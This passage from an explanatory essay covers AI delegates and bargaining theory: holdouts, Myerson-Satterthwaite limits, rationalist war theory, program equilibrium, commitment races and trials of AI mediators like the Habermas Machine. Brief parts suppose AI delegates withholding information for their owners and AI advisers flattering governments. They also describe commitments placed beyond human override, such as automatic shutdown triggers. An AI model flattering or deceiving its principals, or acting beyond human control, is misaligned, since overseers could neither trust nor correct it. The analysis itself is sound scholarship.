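Even perfectly loyal delegates can fail to close the factory. If all 100 neighbours share the bill of 61, each pays 0.61 and gains 0.39. A neighbour who stays out while the others go ahead gains the full 1, because nobody can keep clean air from people who didn't pay. The buyout still works with 61 contributors, so 39 neighbours can stay out. Every delegate has reason to make its owner one of those 39, but if 40 stay out, the other 60 gain too little to cover the bill and the deal fails.

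A contract that takes effect only if all 100 sign would solve this problem if one refusal really ended the deal, since everyone should then sign. But the other 99 would still gain by buying out the factory without the refuser, and fast, easy bargaining lets them draw up a new contract in seconds. A delegate that foresees this will refuse to sign the first contract. The low transaction costs that make the deal easier to arrange therefore also make a threat to abandon it less credible.

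*The AI Layoff Trap* (2026) finds a similar problem in a model of automation. A firm that replaces its workers saves on wages, but those workers then spend less, and part of the loss falls on other firms. If an AI agent bargains for each worker with that worker's firm, excess automation falls but doesn't end. Bargaining among the firms doesn't end it either, because they face a social dilemma and free negotiation alone doesn't bind them. This is consistent with Coase, who counted checking contracts among the costs of a deal.

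If a deal really does need everyone's consent, the problem is holdouts rather than free-riding. Suppose 100 neighbours have a right to clean air, and a factory would bring its owner 120. The smoke would cost each neighbour either 0.50 or 1.50, with equal chances, and only that neighbour knows which. The total loss is almost certain to be close to 100, so the owner should be able to buy everyone's consent. But a neighbour who would lose 0.50 can claim 1.50. The lie earns that neighbour an extra 1 and is very unlikely to push the total past 120. If everyone reasons this way, the claims add up to 150 and the factory doesn't open.

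Mailath and Postlewaite (1990), in *Asymmetric Information Bargaining Problems with Many Agents*, proved that the chance of an efficient project going ahead falls towards zero as the group grows, if everyone must agree and each person's gain or loss is known only to them and independent of the others'. They also give an example in which this happens even though everyone knows the project is worthwhile.

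*Efficient Bilateral Trade* notes that many economists have shown the opposite for ordinary markets, where trade approaches full efficiency as the number of buyers and sellers grows. A seller who asks too much loses the customer to another seller, whereas a resident with a veto has no competitor. AI that brings more people into a negotiation should therefore help more with renting flats than with reducing air pollution.

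Krier's safeguards are meant to address this. He argues that members of a bargaining club have no reason to exaggerate, because they all receive the same price and a high claim might prevent the deal. But suppose three homeowners need payments of 10, 10 and 40 to agree, and the developer can pay up to 90. They need only 60 in total, so the building should go ahead. An equal split gives them at most 30 each, so the third homeowner refuses. The club could pay everyone the highest claim, but that would cost 120. If it paid each homeowner what they claimed, they would all have reason to exaggerate again.

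The other two safeguards are stronger because they weaken the veto. One taxes residents on the value they claim for their homes. At a rate of 1%, a resident who claims a home is worth $10 million must pay $100,000 a year, whether the claim is a bluff or sincere. The other makes blockers compensate would-be tenants, which also discourages a veto but gives the tenants' delegates a reason to exaggerate the tenants' losses. Krier says that such institutions can be voluntary, but few holdouts would agree to a tax on holding out. Governments already overcome holdouts by forcing owners to sell land for roads. AI might help governments set fairer compensation, but this would improve regulation rather than replace it.

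### What neither side will reveal

Myerson and Satterthwaite (1983) proved in *Efficient Mechanisms for Bilateral Trading* that private information can prevent good deals even between two people, whatever bargaining procedure they use.

Their main example has one seller, who values the object at *c*, and one buyer, who values it at *v*. Each value is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, and each party knows only their own. They should trade whenever *v* is greater than *c*, which happens half the time. The average gain in those cases is 1/3, so perfect trading would yield 1/6 per meeting on average.

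Now suppose the buyer and seller each name a price, and they trade at the midpoint if the buyer's price is at least as high as the seller's. A buyer who bids a little less than the object is worth to them risks losing the deal but pays less if it goes through. The seller has the same reason to ask for more. In the best-known equilibrium, where both strategies are linear, the buyer bids 2*v*/3 + 1/12 and the seller asks for 2*c*/3 + 1/4. A buyer who values the object at 0.80 bids about 0.62 and a seller who values it at 0.60 asks for 0.65, so they don't trade, even though trading would have produced a gain of 0.20.

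With these strategies, they trade only when *v* exceeds *c* by at least 1/4. The table compares this with perfect trading:

| | Perfect trading | Best possible without a subsidy |
|---|---|---|
| When they trade | *v* is greater than *c* | *v* is at least *c* + 1/4 |
| Share of meetings that end in a trade | 1/2 | 9/32, or about 28% |
| Average gain per meeting | 1/6 | 9/64, or about 84% of 1/6 |

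They lose almost half of the worthwhile trades but only 16% of the value, because the trades they lose are the least valuable. Myerson and Satterthwaite proved that no other procedure does better on average, as long as either party can refuse to take part and no outsider puts in money.

With outside money, the buyer could pay *c* while the seller receives *v*. Neither could improve their own price by lying, so both could safely tell the truth, and they would make every worthwhile trade. But each would receive the whole gain, *v* − *c*, so someone else would have to cover the difference between the two prices. That would cost 1/6 per meeting on average, as much as the trades are worth in total, and the proof shows that no smaller subsidy would be enough.

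An AI mediator can't get around this by inventing a better procedure. If the two parties tell a trusted mediator their true values, and it haggles for each of them exactly as they would have, the result is the same. So anything people can achieve by bargaining, they can also achieve by being honest with a suitable mediator. Myerson and Satterthwaite therefore needed to show only that no such mediator could be fully efficient.

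Better reasoning doesn't necessarily help either. The 84% figure applies to parties who reason perfectly about each other, but experiments suggest that most people think only a few steps ahead. Crawford (2015), in *Efficient Mechanisms for Level-k Bilateral Trading*, worked out how such people would do under the split-the-difference rule. Two people who think one step ahead both bargain too aggressively and trade only when the gap is at least 1/2, which captures about half of the possible gain. Two people who think two steps ahead expect a tough opponent, so they bargain less aggressively and trade when the gap is at least 1/6, which captures about 93% of the possible gain, more than perfect reasoners capture. Replacing human bargainers with delegates that reason perfectly could therefore lead to more deals or fewer, depending on how the humans were bargaining.

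AI might do more by making the information less private. A mediator that could inspect a seller's accounts might not need to take the seller's word for the cost. But no document records how much a resident dislikes noise. Krier expects delegates to learn such things from long experience with their owners, and to protect them with zero-knowledge proofs, which can show that a statement is true without revealing the data behind it. A delegate might use one to prove that it is honestly reporting what it has learned. Its owner could still have misled it, though, and Shahidi and colleagues expect delegates to withhold information when this gets their owners a better price.

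The theorem also applies only when it is uncertain whether a deal is worthwhile. If everyone knows that the object is worth between 0 and 1 to the seller and between 2 and 3 to the buyer, they can trade at 1.5. *Bargaining among partners* (Loertscher and Marx, 2024) shows that when the gap between the two ranges is large enough, bargaining is efficient whoever owns the object and whoever has more bargaining power. With a smaller gap, bargaining power still matters. Suppose buyers' values are spread evenly between 1 and 2, and a seller with a cost of 0.50 can make a single final offer. The seller does best by asking for 1.25, which loses a quarter of the buyers even though all of those sales would have been worthwhile. Cheap bargaining is therefore most promising where the gains are large and obvious and the only obstacle is the cost of arranging the deal.

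### Who starts with the rights, and who can pay

In the factory example, the neighbours pay at least 60 for clean air if the factory has the right to pollute, and nothing if they have a right to clean air. Efficiency doesn't determine which arrangement is fair. Rights also have to exist before anyone can trade them. The survey *Microeconomic Foundations of Multi-Agent Learning* (2026) reports that AI systems still learning how to act may likewise be unable to reach the best total outcome without property rights, though suitable payments can restore a version of Coase's result.

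Krier accepts that setting the starting rights is a constitutional choice that delegates cannot make. He would begin with the rights courts have built up over centuries and let democratic politics change them, with delegates helping citizens to deliberate. But this leaves the hardest disputes to the political institutions he describes as slow and captured. Easier bargaining may also add to their work, because a right to make noise becomes more valuable once neighbours can easily pay for quiet.

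Wealth affects bargains even when the rights are clear. In Krier's example, a poor farmer sells a rich factory the right to pollute because the farmer needs cash now. The farmer accepts the deal freely, but the low price reflects the farmer's poverty as well as how much the farmer minds the smoke. People also often demand much more to give up something they own than they would pay to get it. Krier leaves open whether a delegate should correct for this tendency or represent it faithfully.

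Krier's first reply to the concern about inequality is that good delegates will become cheap, much as a billionaire's phone is no better than anyone else's, and that governments can give vouchers to people who can't afford one. Shahidi and colleagues are less sure, because a delegate might perform better with more computing power. In that case the price could rise with the stakes, and rich people would have the better negotiator when it mattered most. Even if everyone had identical delegates, rich people would have more money to bid. Krier's second reply addresses this more directly by using money for commercial matters such as delivery routes, and equal votes for matters such as the character of a neighbourhood. Somebody would still have to decide which matters belong in which group, and a developer and a resident may well disagree about a building.

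### Rulers who cannot bind themselves

The economist Daron Acemoglu asked in 2003 why there is no political version of the Coase theorem. Suppose a ruler takes 20 a year from an economy that produces 100. A reform would raise production to 150 but remove the ruler from power. The citizens could promise the ruler 30 a year for stepping down, and everyone would be richer. But once the ruler has gone, the citizens have no reason to pay. If the ruler stays and promises to stop taking money, no court can enforce that promise either. The deal fails even if the two sides can negotiate without any effort or expense.

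*The Political Coase Theorem* tested this idea in a laboratory. Players reached better outcomes for the group when they had more ways to make binding promises, even if only some players had them, and even if using them shifted power from one player to another. In this experiment, the ability to make binding promises accounted for some of the gains that the Coase theorem attributes to free bargaining.

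Krier calls the problem tricky and suggests countermeasures. Public records of everyone's agreements would make it politically riskier for a ruler to seize property or take bribes, and AI could audit public spending and look for corruption. These measures would help most where voters or judges can already punish a ruler, because a ruler who faces neither could switch off the audit.

### When friction is useful

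Making bargaining easier also removes effort that was useful because it showed how much people wanted something. Suppose a keen applicant values a job at 10 and a half-hearted one values it at 1. If a tailored letter takes effort worth 3, only the keen applicant writes one, so the employer can tell that whoever sends a letter is keen. If AI cuts the effort to 0.01, both apply. Applying takes less time, but the employer has more letters to read and can no longer tell who is keen from the fact that they applied. A reader raised this objection in a comment on the Cosmos Institute blog, which published Krier's essay, and the essay doesn't address it.

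Shahidi and colleagues expect websites to deliberately restore the obstacles that AI removes, for example by charging for each post or checking that an account belongs to a real person. The internet company Cloudflare already lets websites charge AI systems for reading their pages. A fee of 3 would again deter the half-hearted applicant, and unlike an evening spent on a letter, the money isn't wasted, because someone else receives it. But time is distributed more equally than money, so a fee also deters keen applicants who can't afford it. AI-written applications have already flooded some real markets, providing a test of this argument.

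Some people also like the friction. Slides for a talk on *The Coasean Singularity?* (Horton, Shahidi and colleagues, 2025) mention the novelist Kurt Vonnegut, who wrote about the pleasure of going out to buy an envelope. Another commenter on Krier's essay wrote that much of the pricing he describes is already possible and that people hate it. A neighbour who turns the music down as a favour may resent being sent a bill instead. Delegates would hide the haggling, but people would still know that their neighbours had put a price on quiet.

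### Harms that nobody can price

In the one firm limit on his proposal, Krier would have the state forbid actions that could cause a catastrophe rather than let people bargain over them. He concedes that delegates could do little to stop somebody who wants to release a deadly pathogen, because such a person is not looking for a deal.

Prices also fail here for other reasons, even when nobody means harm. A laboratory that takes a one-in-a-thousand risk of starting a pandemic could never pay for the damage, so a promise to compensate the victims wouldn't make it careful enough. The laboratory would also need permission from everyone on Earth, and unanimous deals are almost impossible in large groups.

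In Krier's system, the state also has to enforce agreements. If the trucking company agrees to pay for using a street and then doesn't, a court has to make it pay. Krier hopes that bargaining between delegates might one day help with disputes between countries, but countries have no such court.

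## Theory: promises, threats and trust between rivals

Without a court to enforce it, a deal between rival states lasts only as long as each side wants to keep it. The same may be true of deals between AI delegates whose owners are anonymous or live under different laws. Much of the theory about such deals comes from the study of war, where failing to agree does the most harm.

### Why rivals fight when a deal would suit both

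In *Rationalist Explanations for War*, Fearon (1995) tried to explain why states fight wars at all. Wars use up lives and money, so both sides would do better to agree beforehand on whatever settlement the war would end in. The fact that nothing stops states from using force doesn't explain why they would choose such a destructive way of getting what they want.

Suppose countries A and B dispute territory worth 100. Each has an even chance of winning a war, which would cost each of them 10. Fighting is then worth 50 − 10 = 40 to each side, so both prefer any deal that gives A between 40 and 60. Fearon calls this the bargaining range. Its width of 20 equals the combined cost of the war. If A were much stronger and had an 80% chance of winning, the range would run from 70 to 90 and be just as wide, so unequal power alone doesn't explain war.

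The range can vanish if the two sides disagree about who would win. If each thinks it has a 70% chance, each expects 60 from fighting and demands at least that much, but there is only 100 to divide. Fearon argues that fully rational governments with the same information would make the same estimate, so each must know something the other doesn't, such as the quality of its weapons or how long its people would put up with a war.

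They could tell each other, but both have reason to bluff. If A convinces B that A's chance of winning is 70% rather than 50%, the range moves from 40–60 to 60–80. A weak country would make the same claim as a strong one, so the claim proves nothing. Some states may fight partly to show how strong they are.

AI could reduce this disagreement by giving both sides a better picture of each other's forces. It could also make the disagreement worse, because satellite images can show how many tanks a country has but not how good its software is. A country that demonstrates a cyberattack to prove its strength also shows its rival which weakness to repair. An AI adviser that tells a government what it wants to hear could make that government overconfident, although Fearon would count this as a failure of rationality.

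A large advantage to striking first can also rule out peace, even if both sides agree on all the facts. If whoever attacks first wins 70% of the time, each side expects 60 from a surprise attack, and again no division gives both of them that much. In this example, peace becomes impossible once the attacker's chance of winning exceeds 60%. Fearon doubts that this often causes war by itself. European leaders believed strongly in striking first in 1914, but they had lived at peace with the same weapons until then. He thinks a first-strike advantage more often narrows the range of deals both sides would accept, which makes other problems harder to solve. AI could increase the advantage by speeding up cyberattacks, or reduce it by improving defences.

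Fearon is less persuaded that countries fight because they can't divide what they want. France and Prussia went to war after a dispute over which prince should rule Spain, and a throne can't be divided. But states can usually offer money or a concession on another issue instead. Mafia bosses have apparently avoided wars by drawing lots for construction contracts.

His account deliberately leaves out irrational leaders and leaders who leave their soldiers to suffer the harm of war. It is also better at explaining what makes war possible than at predicting particular wars. *War Is in the Error Term* argues that Fearon's conditions are necessary but not sufficient, and that explaining why one crisis leads to war and another doesn't is like explaining why a coin came up heads. AI that makes rivals disagree about their strength would therefore make war possible without making it certain.

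### When power is about to shift

Two countries that know everything about each other may still fight if one of them is about to become much stronger. Suppose countries A and B have 100 at stake this year and a total of 400 in all later years, and the winner of a war takes everything that remains. They are evenly matched now, but next year A's chance of winning will rise to 90%. A war costs each side 10, as before.

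If B fights now, it has an even chance of winning the full 500, so it expects 250 − 10 = 240. If B waits, A can give it at most the whole 100 this year. Next year, A could expect 360 − 10 = 350 from a war and won't accept less, which leaves B with at most 50. Peace is worth at most 100 + 50 = 150 to B, so B attacks.

This is bad for A too, because A also expects only 240 from a war now. If they split the 500 evenly, each would be 10 better off. But A would have to give B at least 150 next year, when it could get away with giving 50 or less, and it has no way to commit to that now. Fearon stresses that B fears the peace it would have to accept later, not a later attack. Germany's leaders had a similar fear in 1914, as they saw Russia's army grow. Russia might have liked to promise restraint in the Balkans, but nobody could have held it to that promise once it was stronger.

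One remedy is for the rising country to give up some of its new strength. If A could limit its later chance of winning to 60%, B could get at least 150 next year by threatening to fight. With this year's 100, B would get at least 250, more than it expects from fighting now. European powers that gained territory were once expected to let their rivals gain some too, and sometimes did.

AI could make such shifts larger and more sudden. In *Demonstrating Restraint*, Patell and Guest (2026) consider what might happen if other countries believed AI was about to give the United States an overwhelming and lasting advantage. They say it is not at all clear that such an advantage is possible, but fear of it could be enough to provoke an attack. They ask how the United States could convince its rivals that it would not use its power to destroy them.

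In their model, a government can't show good faith by spending money. Suppose a war would cost the United States 10, and crushing its rivals would be worth 100 to an aggressive American government and nothing to a restrained one. A restrained government would pay up to 10 to avoid the war, while an aggressive one would pay up to 110, because it also wants the chance to crush its rivals later. An aggressive government would therefore match any payment a restrained one was willing to make, so its rivals couldn't tell from a payment which kind of government they faced.

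A penalty for breaking the promise works better, since only a government that breaks its word faces it. In the same example, a penalty of 100 or more would make even an aggressive government keep its promise, so rivals wouldn't need to know which kind of government they faced. But Patell and Guest doubt that damage to America's reputation would be a large enough penalty. Voters might not punish a president for breaking a promise to an adversary, and a country that dominated the world might no longer need other countries' goodwill.

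Governments also change. If the rival would lose 10 from a war and 100 from being crushed, it stays peaceful only if it thinks the chance of a restrained government turning aggressive is at most 10%.

Patell and Guest therefore look at stronger measures, which they describe as speculative:

- **Escrow:** The United States could keep many of its AI chips in another country and use them remotely. The host could seize or destroy the chips if the United States broke its promise. But AI might make the country so rich that it could afford to lose them, or so powerful that it could take them back.
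- **Weapons that can't attack first:** Some weapons might fire only after detecting an attack. Each side would have reason to look for ways to fool them, and to argue for rules that it secretly knew how to get around. A weapon that simply won't work over a rival's territory would be easier to agree on, since it only has to know where it is.
- **Automatic penalties:** An American first strike could trigger the shutdown of the country's own military data centres. A false alarm would then be disastrous, and the United States could try to build new systems without the trigger.

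Rivals would also have to check that no secret AI system lacked these limits, which is one of the hardest parts of any agreement on AI. Patell and Guest conclude that reassurance would be very difficult if rivals were sure that the United States would gain such an advantage and want to use it. They are more hopeful about the realistic case, in which rivals are unsure of both. In the power-shift example, B would do better to wait than to fight if it thought A had only a one-in-four chance of growing stronger. A modest reassurance might therefore be enough to prevent a war in a doubtful case.

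### Programs that read each other

Software might allow promises that people can't make. A person who says "I will cooperate if you do" may change their mind, and nobody can read their thoughts. Tennenholtz (2004) asked in *Program Equilibrium* what would happen if players submitted computer programs that could read each other before choosing a move. Van der Hoek, Witteveen and Wooldridge (2013), in *Program equilibrium*, credit the basic idea to a 1988 article by Howard.

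In the prisoner's dilemma described earlier, each player gets 3 if both cooperate and 2 if both defect, while a lone defector gets 4 and the other player gets 1. Suppose both players submit the same program, which cooperates if the other program's text is identical to its own and defects otherwise. The texts match, so both players get 3. A player who submits anything else gets at most 2, because the other program defects. Neither player can gain by switching programs, so they cooperate even though they play only once.

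But programs like these can also support unfair deals. Suppose both programs are written so that the first player defects 40% of the time while the second always cooperates. The first player gets 3.4 on average and the second gets 2.2. If the second player submits a different program, the first player's program always defects, which leaves the second with at most 2. This is also an equilibrium. Tennenholtz proved that programs can support any outcome that the players' strategies can produce, as long as each player gets at least the payoff that the others could hold them down to. Being able to read each other's programs therefore makes cooperation possible but doesn't determine who benefits most from it.

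The matching test is also fragile, because a single extra space would make two otherwise identical programs defect. *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* (Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer) studies programs that run each other instead of comparing texts, so two programs that behave the same way get the same treatment. *Robust program equilibrium* (Oesterheld, 2018) proposes one that occasionally cooperates without running the other program and otherwise does whatever the other program would do against it. If it cooperates this way 10% of the time, two copies run each other about ten levels deep on average before one cooperates and the rest follow. A program that always defects gets 2.2 against it, while one that cooperates gets 3.

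Hammond and colleagues note that mutual code-reading has no practical uses yet. Nobody can tell what a language model will do by reading the billions of numbers inside it, and an owner might show one system and run another. The British agency ARIA is backing research on such problems through a programme of nearly £50 million, described in *Scaling Trust*, to help AI agents negotiate and check on each other securely. Marro's *Benchmarking automated mechanism design* describes one of the programme's early projects, on contracts between language-model agents that don't trust each other.

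Even a perfect version wouldn't solve the power-shift problem on its own. A program binds a country only in matters the program controls. Country A would have to give its program lasting control over its army, or next year's government could replace the program.

### Mediators that keep secrets

Rivals may not want to show each other their programs. They could instead tell their secrets to a trusted mediator that reveals only the result. In the dispute over territory, each country would tell the mediator the smallest share it would accept. The mediator would announce a division if the two demands added up to 100 or less, and otherwise say that no deal was possible. Neither country would learn the other's exact limit, so they could try for a deal without giving away much if they failed. An AI mediator might run on sealed hardware that both sides had inspected, and erase the secrets afterwards.

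Even if an AI mediator kept each country's secrets, both would still have reason to exaggerate their demands, and the limits that Myerson and Satterthwaite proved would still apply. A mediator could do more if it could inspect each side's forces. If both countries thought they had a 70% chance of winning and the mediator could show that the true figure was 50%, the bargaining range would reopen. But a country that expected 70% and heard 50% would learn that its rival was stronger than it looked. Its generals might also not believe the mediator.

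Researchers have tested AI mediators on people, and the theory also covers mediators that don't need to know any secrets. Madmon and Tennenholtz, in *Agentic AI Design Should be Mediated to Promote Social Welfare*, imagine two firms whose AI delegates need a common format for negotiating. One firm prefers ordinary language and the other structured messages. If they use the same format, the firm that prefers it gets 5 and the other gets 3. If they choose different formats, each loses 2. In the equilibrium where both choose at random, they fail to match about half the time and average about 0.9 each. If a mediator flips a coin and tells both which format to use, each gets 4 on average, and neither gains by disobeying.

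A mediator can also promise a payment that it never has to make. Suppose it offers a bonus of 8 to any firm that uses ordinary language when the other doesn't. Ordinary language is then the better choice for each firm whatever the other does, so both use it and the mediator pays nothing. This works only if the firms believe the mediator would pay.

Madmon and Tennenholtz argue that mediators should get involved even earlier, when people choose which delegates to use. In one example, two firms choose cheap AI models, and one of them adds a tool that strengthens its bargaining position. Each gets a payoff of 3.90. With better models and no tool, they would have got 3.91 and 4.23. If a platform bans the tool, both still choose cheap models, and their combined payoff rises from 7.80 to 8.47. But the firm that loses its tool gets only 3.85, so it would have no reason to accept the ban unless the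 other firm shared some of the gain.

### When a well-informed helper does harm

Better information can make the side that has it worse off. Mattsson, Berker and colleagues (2026), in *Fundamental Impossibility Results in AI Safety*, prove this with a game between an attacker and a defender. The defender is equally likely to be strong or weak, and the attacker doesn't know which. In each cell below, the defender's payoff comes first:

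| Attacker's choice | If the defender is strong | If the defender is weak |
|---|---|---|
| Major attack | 0, −2 | −10, 3 |
| Minor attack | 2, 1 | 2, 2 |
| No attack | 3, 2 | 3, 0 |

Without more information, the attacker expects 0.5 from a major attack, 1.5 from a minor one and 1 from none. It chooses the minor attack, and the defender gets 2.

Now the defender gets an AI helper that knows how strong the defender is and can prove it publicly. If the defender is strong, the helper proves it and the attacker stays away. If the helper says nothing, the attacker infers that the defender is weak and launches a major attack. The defender gets 3 half the time and −10 the other half, an average of −3.5. The defender would be better off without the helper, even though the helper wants exactly what the defender wants and makes no mistakes.

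Telling the defender in private doesn't always avoid the problem. In another example by Mattsson and colleagues, the helper gives useful information only to the defender, but the attacker knows this and changes its plan, and the defender's payoff falls from 3 to 2. In both cases, the helper could avoid the harm if it could commit in advance to saying nothing. Without that commitment, it will speak whenever speaking helps at the time.

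These examples show that such harm is possible, not that it is common. The first also assumes that the two sides can't make a deal. If the payoffs were money, a weak defender could pay the attacker 5 to stay away. The attacker would get more than the 3 it gains from a major attack, and the defender would end up with −2 instead of −10. This would work only if the attacker kept its word after taking the money.

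### Races to commit

The same ability to commit that would save the defender can also lead to disaster. In the game of chicken, each side can yield or hold firm. A's payoff comes first:

| | B yields | B holds firm |
|---|---|---|
| A yields | 3, 3 | 2, 4 |
| A holds firm | 4, 2 | 0, 0 |

If B sees that A has irrevocably committed to holding firm, B should yield, because 2 is better than 0. Whoever commits first therefore gets 4. *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024) warns that competing AI assistants could enter an "arms race" in commitments, because an assistant that can bind itself gets a better deal for its owner.

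The danger is that both delegates commit early without checking what the other has done. Both then hold firm, and both get 0. This can happen even if neither owner is foolish. If A thinks there is less than a one-in-three chance that B has committed, committing blindly gives A a higher average payoff than yielding, and B can reason the same way.

A more careful delegate would first check whether its rival had already committed, and yield if it had. This avoids the crash but gives the careful delegate a payoff of only 2 against a rival that never checks. Owners may therefore prefer delegates that don't check, and may want everyone to know that they don't.

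Rivals can avoid the race to commit first if they simultaneously submit programs that read each other's code. Each program could yield to an exact copy of itself and hold firm against any other program. If both players submitted this program, they would get 3 each, and a player who switched to a different one would get at most 2. But if one side can publish its program before the other chooses, it can publish one that always holds firm. The other side then does best to yield, so each side again has a reason to commit first.

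Hammond and colleagues point out that some commitments are believable only if no human can cancel them, which gives people a reason to hand control to machines. The Soviet Union built a system called Dead Hand to guarantee that it could retaliate with nuclear weapons even if its leaders were dead. The system may have discouraged an attack, but people would have had little chance to stop it once it was triggered. Researchers now study how language models behave in simulated nuclear crises.

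Letting a human overrule the machine is safer, but it doesn't prevent every mistake. In 2003, during the Iraq war, an automated American missile defence system shot down a British plane, killing both people on board. Its operators had one minute to overrule it and decided to trust it. Hammond and colleagues also suggest building AI systems that can renegotiate their commitments when circumstances change. This would make mistakes less dangerous, but a commitment that is too easy to renegotiate won't reassure anyone.

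### Why the power to promise is also the power to threaten

The same commitment device can support a promise or a threat. Suppose A could launch a cyberattack that would cost B 40 and cost A 10, and A demands 30 to call it off. If A can't commit itself, B can refuse, since A would lose 10 by attacking and gain nothing. Now suppose A first places 50 in escrow, to be forfeited if B refuses to pay and A fails to attack. The threat becomes believable because backing down would cost A 50 and attacking only 10, so B is better off paying 30 than losing 40.

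A could use the same service and deposit to reassure B, by agreeing to forfeit the 50 if it ever attacked. Only the condition would differ. A service that checked the condition could reject threats, but a state might build its own service that accepted them.

B could try to protect itself by committing never to pay. If A knows this in advance, it has no reason to make the threat. But if A has already bound itself to attack unless B pays, the two commitments lead to the attack that both wanted to avoid. So in blackmail too, each side has a reason to commit before the other does.

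Hammond and colleagues prefer to build trust through reputation where possible. People can get a reputation for carrying out threats as well as for keeping promises, but they have to spend resources carrying out the threats and escape punishment afterwards. Reputation therefore favours cooperation somewhat more than an escrow device does. It requires a way to recognise the same AI agent from one deal to the next, so they suggest giving each agent a unique identifier. Reputation would help least with a country that expected to become too powerful to care about it.

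### Whether mutual consent favours cooperation

One way to separate promises from threats is to require everyone bound by a commitment to agree to it before it takes effect. B would never sign the blackmail contract, because the contract would leave it worse off. In the game of chicken, both sides could sign a contract to yield. Each would then get 3, compared with an average of about 2.67 in the equilibrium where both choose at random.

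Consent protects B only if B can safely refuse. If A already has an army at the border, B may sign a contract that gives away most of its territory, because the threatened war would leave it even worse off. A rule about contracts does not prevent threats that A can make without a contract.

Being able to make binding promises can even invite such pressure. Patell and Guest worry that if the United States could bind itself not to destroy its rivals, those rivals might try to force it into other commitments. A government that can't bind itself can at least answer such demands by saying that its promise would be worthless.

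The parties' consent also doesn't protect people outside the deal. *Voluntary Commitments Lead to Efficiency* gives the example of sellers who promise to match any competitor's lower price. Two firms each sell one unit at a price of 8, and each unit costs 2 to make, so each firm earns 6. If one of them cut its price to 7, it would normally win both customers and earn 10. But if the other firm automatically matches the cut, each still sells one unit and earns only 5, so neither cuts its price. The promise therefore keeps prices high, though customers may think it protects them from high prices.

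Mutual consent favours cooperation most when each side can walk away safely and the deal doesn't harm anyone else. Two AI delegates arranging a delivery could meet both conditions. An agreement between two states to divide a third state's territory would harm the third state, even if both signed willingly and kept all their promises to each other.

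## Experiments in which AI mediates or sets rules for a group

A mediator that works in theory may still fail if people distrust, misunderstand or ignore it. Researchers have therefore tested AI mediators and planners with real people, mostly small groups of strangers recruited online. The groups argued about politics, chose between job candidates or divided money.

*Leveraging AI for democratic discourse* (Argyle, Bail and colleagues, 2023) describes an early trial that aimed to improve political arguments. One person in a divisive online conversation had an AI assistant that suggested messages, which the person could use, edit or ignore. The other person rated the conversation more highly, and both became more willing to let political opponents express their views. Their positions on policy did not change.

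### How the Habermas Machine works

Tessler, Bakker and colleagues (2024), in *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation*, tried to produce agreement itself. They built an AI mediator called the Habermas Machine, after the theorist Jürgen Habermas, who proposed that rational people would come to agree if they could deliberate under ideal conditions. Groups of about five UK residents considered questions such as whether to lower the voting age to 16. Each question took about 15 minutes:

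1. Each person privately writes a short opinion, usually with reasons.
2. A language model reads all the opinions and drafts 16 possible group statements.
3. Another model predicts how each person would rank the drafts, judging from what that person wrote.
4. The software treats the predicted rankings as ballots in an election and keeps the winning draft. It repeats the process to produce a few statements.
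5. People rank these statements themselves, and the same voting rule picks the group's favourite.
6. Each person privately criticises the favourite. The machine writes new versions that take the criticisms into account, and the group votes again.
7. People choose between the original favourite and the revised one.

The voting rule prevents near-copies of a statement from splitting its vote, which matters because a language model may write many similar drafts. A follow-up paper, *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?* (Tessler, Evans and colleagues, 2026), reports that the simulated election did the most to produce statements people endorsed.

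### Comparison with human mediators

To compare the AI with human mediators, Tessler and colleagues formed 75 groups of six and randomly chose one member of each to mediate. The mediators were trained and earned a bonus whenever the group preferred their statement. The other members preferred the AI's statement to the mediator's 56% of the time. The AI's statements were longer, but people still agreed with them more after the researchers allowed for length. Outside raters found the AI's statements clearer and more informative, but no fairer as summaries and no better at including the minority's view.

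The human mediators were amateurs, so a professional might have done better than the AI. The experiment also left out the round of criticism. In other groups, which did have one, people preferred the revised statement to the original about two-thirds of the time. The AI's main advantage may be speed, since it wrote a statement in seconds while people needed several minutes.

Members of each group also moved closer to agreement. The researchers measured this by subtracting the percentage on one side of an issue from the percentage on the other, so a group that splits 3–2 scores 20 and one that splits 4–1 scores 60. Scores rose by about 8 points on average. In a group of five, one person switching to the majority side adds 40 points, so the average gain is equivalent to one such switch for every five groups.

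In a comparison condition, 372 people rated each other's opinions without a mediator, and their scores did not change. But they read the opinions without discussing them, so the experiment doesn't show that AI mediation works better than ordinary conversation. Groups also seemed to converge when a human mediator wrote the statement they preferred, so the benefit may come from having a mediator rather than from using AI.

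### Agreeing on words and agreeing to act

People can endorse a statement without agreeing on what to do. Tessler and colleagues accept that some people may approve of a statement because it came from a fair process, not because it matches their own view. A statement such as "some of us want a lower voting age and others don't" might satisfy everyone without settling whether to lower it.

Participants in these sessions also didn't have to act on the result. All the states that fish for mackerel could endorse a statement that catches should follow scientific advice, but each would still gain by catching more. A shared statement could achieve more in a stag hunt, where talking can be enough to bring about cooperation.

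Some critics think agreement is the wrong goal. *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026) summarises Volpe's argument that Habermas himself did not want to organise deliberation around consensus. It also reports Palomo Hernández's objection that the machine's training data, target and method of combining opinions all build in a view of what deliberation is for.

The rule for combining people's ratings can change which statement wins, so somebody has to pick the rule before the discussion starts. Suppose five people all rate statement B at 6 out of 10, while three of them rate statement A at 9 and the other two rate it at 2. A has the higher total, 31 to 30, and would win a majority vote, but a rule that protects the least satisfied person would choose B.

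People can also gain by exaggerating their ratings. If the two dissenters claim to rate A at 0, its total falls to 27 and B wins. Tessler and colleagues mention this weakness of adding up ratings in their follow-up. The Habermas Machine uses rankings, which don't record how strongly people say they feel, although people can sometimes gain by misreporting a ranking too.

### AI facilitators in live discussions

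Newer experiments have put AI into group chats. In *LLM Facilitation of Group Decision-Making*, Córdova, Chiang and colleagues (2026) asked 138 groups of three to choose the best of three job candidates. Each candidate had ten ratings. All three members saw four of them, and each member also saw two that the others didn't. Each member's own information pointed to a different candidate, so they had to share what they knew to find the best one. Each member earned a $1.50 bonus if all three chose correctly.

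The AI did not know the ratings or the right answer. It summarised the discussion, encouraged quiet members to speak and suggested alternatives when the group seemed to agree too quickly. In some groups it wrote to everyone at once, and in others it sent each member private messages. Without AI, 15 of 46 groups (33%) unanimously chose the right candidate. With AI, 26 of 46 groups (57%) did so with each kind of messaging.

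This is a large improvement, but with so few groups the true effect could be much smaller or larger. Part of it may come from the AI getting members to vote the same way. Groups with AI were far more likely to be unanimous, and those that received private messages did not share significantly more of their private information about the best candidate.

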